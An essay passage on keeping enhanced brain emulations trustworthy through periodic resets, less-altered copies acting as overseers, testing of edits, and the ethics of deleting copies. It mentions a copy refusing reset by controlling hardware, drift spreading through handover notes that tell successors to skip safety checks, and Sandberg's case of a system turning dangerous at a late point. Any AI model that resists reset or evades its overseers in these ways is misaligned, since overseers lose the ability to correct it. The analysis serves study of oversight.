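At a speed factor of 1,000, a subjective month lasts 44 minutes of calendar time. An operator who resets a copy every subjective month replaces her about 33 times a day, or 12,000 times a year.

Regular resets are very effective against slow drift. The copy whose chance of a breach doubled every 20 subjective years committed about 44 breaches in 200 years. With monthly resets, her chance would stay near its starting value of 0.01% per occasion, and she would commit an average of 0.3 breaches over the same period.

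However, the work continues after each reset, and the fresh copy has to learn about it from her predecessor's notes. Suppose that after a month of frustrating delays, one copy decides a safety check is pointless and recommends in her notes that the next copy skip it. The next copy reads this as advice from a version of herself with a month more experience, and will probably take it. After thousands of handovers, the project could be doing things that would have appalled the original, even though no copy ever ran for more than a month. Software and business agreements also outlast the copy who made them. If she is designing a successor, such as an AI, resetting her does not change the successor.

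Forethought describes some checks that would help. Before an important decision, an operator could start several fresh copies and give each a different summary of the situation, with the arguments in a different order. If the copies' conclusions depended on the order, the operator would have reason to distrust them. The operator could also restart an older saved copy, give it a short, accurate account of the plan, and ask whether the plan broke a rule that the emulated person had never wanted anyone to break. Taking a majority vote among many copies would remove random drift, but it wouldn't help if they all found the same bad argument convincing, which is quite likely among copies of one person.

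Resets can make a copy easier to manipulate. An outsider can try a new story after each reset, and the copy won't remember the earlier ones. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the outsider has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 attempts. Keeping a log of past attempts could protect the copy, but the log, like other notes passed between copies, could carry drift.

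Resetting a copy doesn't undo changes that the operator made before he saved her state. If he edited her first, every fresh copy has the edit. If he selected a state in which she was unusually careless, she is careless again at the start of every run. He could go back to an older state, but he would lose the benefit of the change. Resets also don't help much with new powers, because a copy can use them to affect people within minutes. A copy who controls the hardware can refuse to be reset.

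The other drawback is lost learning, since spurs, as Hanson notes, give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Long research projects would suffer most. Suppose each copy works for one month of 20 working days and leaves notes that take a day to read. The 21st copy would then spend her entire month reading. Her predecessors could write shorter summaries, but these tend to leave out the dead ends and hunches that researchers often work from.

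Shulman's method for longer jobs is to save a new state once the copy has learned what she needs. This keeps her learning but also any drift, so the operator has to test each new state almost as thoroughly as the first. If he saves one every subjective year, the copy who starts from the 20th has aged 20 years despite the resets.

As a compromise for research and engineering, Forethought proposes experimenting to find the smallest change that gives a trusted system a skill it needs, then testing the result. The altered system could then think about its subject for a long time, supervised by copies who have spent much less time on it and who would have to approve every new insight or design.

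### Less altered copies as overseers

Bostrom's panel of unenhanced colleagues can become a permanent institution. Less altered emulations oversee more altered ones as enhancement proceeds in small steps, so the cleverest members are not in charge. If a step goes wrong, the overseers can reset whoever took it before anyone else takes it. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the relevant chapter of his book, quotes his point that a group's motives depend on how its members are organised as well as on what each wants. A strong dictatorship might act as though it had the dictator's will, and a democracy as though it had something like an average of its members' wills. An institution of emulations could therefore be more trustworthy than its most altered members.

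It is hard to supervise somebody cleverer than you are. Forethought suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and having several testers with more computing time check each of its decisions. This is easy to arrange with emulations. Ten overseers who each run ten times faster than the enhanced copy could spend 100 hours reviewing each hour of her work. That might well be enough to check a proof that none of them could have found, but it is less likely to be enough to spot the trap in a cleverly written contract.

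Small steps also compound. If each step makes an emulation 5% more capable, 50 steps make her about 11 times more capable. An overseer one step behind could follow what she was doing, but the unaltered people at the top would depend on a long chain of reports. If each level passes on a warning correctly 98% of the time, a warning from the 50th level would reach the top only about 36% of the time. The people at the top could inspect the lowest levels themselves, but they would be the least able to understand what they found.

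*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also founded AI safety organisations, suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations who aren't quite human. He asked what would happen if sacrificing part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. An institution could end up with such emulations through a series of small steps, because each one would look like a modest improvement on the last.

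Anders Sandberg described the worst scenario for AI in general as a system that works reasonably well until a turning point, then suddenly becomes dangerous when it is too late to do anything. An enhanced emulation could follow the same pattern, in which case 49 successful enhancement steps would be poor evidence about the 50th. Sandberg recommended bringing the danger forward to when people could still manage it. An operator could try this by enhancing a few isolated test copies several steps beyond any working copy to find out where things go wrong. The tests would need very good isolation because they aim to produce a dangerous mind.

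The overseers could also fail. If they are all copies of one person, they may share a blind spot. Authority over the others might corrupt them, and they might drift too. Forethought warns that testers who study the same information as their subject could find that it changes their own values. It proposes that any tester who remains unaffected raise the alarm, so that the institution can reset the subject and the testers together. This works only if somebody remains unaffected, which is a good reason to use copies of several different people as overseers and to keep some of them away from the arguments they are guarding against.

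### Ending thousands of copies

Forethought says that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would have "severe ethical problems if applied to human minds". The scale alone is disturbing. At a speed factor of 1,000, resetting an emulation every subjective month would end 12,000 copies a year, and a single machine running hour-long spurs would end nearly nine million. A thorough testing programme also requires deception and destruction, both of which Bradley and Saad listed as wrongs. Some tests would have to be unpleasant, because the operator needs to know how the emulation behaves when frightened.

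An operator can't be sure whether the copies feel anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) discusses the same uncertainty about emulated animals and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. If an operator applied similar reasoning to people, he would treat a copy roughly as he would have to treat the person she was copied from. He could hardly justify frightening her without her consent, and ending her would look a lot like killing.

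Defenders of deletion usually reply that death means something different for someone with copies. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity rather than personal identity. Connectedness consists of direct links between mental states, such as memories and intentions, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. If an hour-old spur is deleted while other copies from the same morning carry on, nearly all of her memories and plans survive in them. Hanson thinks emulations would regard her as a part of themselves that they had chosen not to remember.

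This reply is fairly good for a copy who lives an hour, but it gets weaker the longer she lives. After ten years she has friends and ideas that no other copy shares, so ending her destroys much of what Parfit thought mattered. The survey in which many philosophers accepted survival by teleporter doesn't settle the question because, as Shulman acknowledges, it covered a person's future "descendants" but not "copy-siblings". A copy who ends tonight has no descendants, only siblings who remember this morning but nothing she has done since.

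An argument from Shulman could narrow this gap. Suppose an emulation cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two copies. She cares equally about both, so she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, and she may choose training that has this effect. It is reasonable for her to want this, though the training would change her values.

*my attitude towards death* strongly supports the view that there is no fact about which of two identical copies is the original person. It adds that in a future with duplication, evolution could easily replace our concept of survival with one in which the survival of a copy is enough. Emulations might then accept deletion because those who objected to it had left fewer copies, so their acceptance would be poor evidence that deletion did them no harm.

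The objection about suffering stands under any theory of identity. If a test frightens a copy, her fear is just as bad for her whether or not somebody very similar survives. A patient who wakes during surgery has suffered even if a drug later removes the memory.

An operator could reduce these wrongs considerably. He could show the original the list of tests before her scan and let her refuse them. He could also let working copies retire instead of ending them. Hanson says slow retirement would be very cheap. A retired copy at a thousandth of human speed would need about a millionth of the computing that a worker needs at 1,000 times human speed. If the worker were reset after each month she experienced, a calendar year would produce 12,000 retired copies, which together would need about 1.2% as much computing as she does. Retired copies from a calendar year of hour-long spurs would need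 almost nine times as much computing as she does, so the operator would have to run them far more slowly still, or store them. Storing a copy's final state at least makes it possible to restart her, and it preserves evidence in case somebody later discovers a breach.

### Judging a proposed change

Suppose an operator wants to give the researcher's copy a simulated stimulant that the original never took, and to run her at 100 times human speed for a subjective year, which would take about three and a half calendar days. He should first name the premises this would break. The drug breaks premise 3. The speed strains premise 4, because a one-hour human review now lasts four subjective days. A year of drift is well within human experience, so the drug deserves most of his attention. If he also planned to keep the most productive of 1,000 drugged variants, he would break premise 5 as well, and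 a good score on a test of character would be weaker evidence in her favour.

Next he should work out how much damage she could do, before asking how likely she is to do any. At the old rate she will have about 15 chances to breach trust. If each breach would cost at most $10,000 and somebody could fix it, even the worst year would cost $150,000. If one of the 15 would let her release a dangerous design, no realistic amount of testing would be enough, and he should remove that opportunity from her job.

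He can then put drugged and undrugged copies through the same staged situations. The comparison is useful even if all the copies suspect a test, because both groups probably suspect it about equally. Suppose five copies fail, all of them drugged. If the drug had no effect and the failures were independent, the chance that all five would be drugged copies is only about 3%. Finding no difference is less informative, since the drug could have made her worse in ways she can hide. Some of the tests should last for months, in case the effects build up slowly. Somebody who doesn't profit from the edit should choose the situations.

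If she passes, he should start with a single working copy that has no more authority than the original had, and use an undrugged copy to check her work. He should reset her every subjective month at first, and keep a saved state from before the drug. He should also change one thing at a time, so that he knows what to reverse if her conduct gets worse.

Before she starts work, he should write down the point at which she will count as a new mind. It could be a number of edits, since even small ones accumulate. It could also be when an undrugged copy hears an accurate account of what the drugged one has been doing and disowns it, or when she becomes too clever for her overseers to follow. As with a limit on edits, somebody outside the project should have the power to enforce whichever point he chooses. A new mind might be more honest than the researcher was, but until she has a record of her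 own, people should trust her about as far as they would trust the researcher's sister with the same test results.
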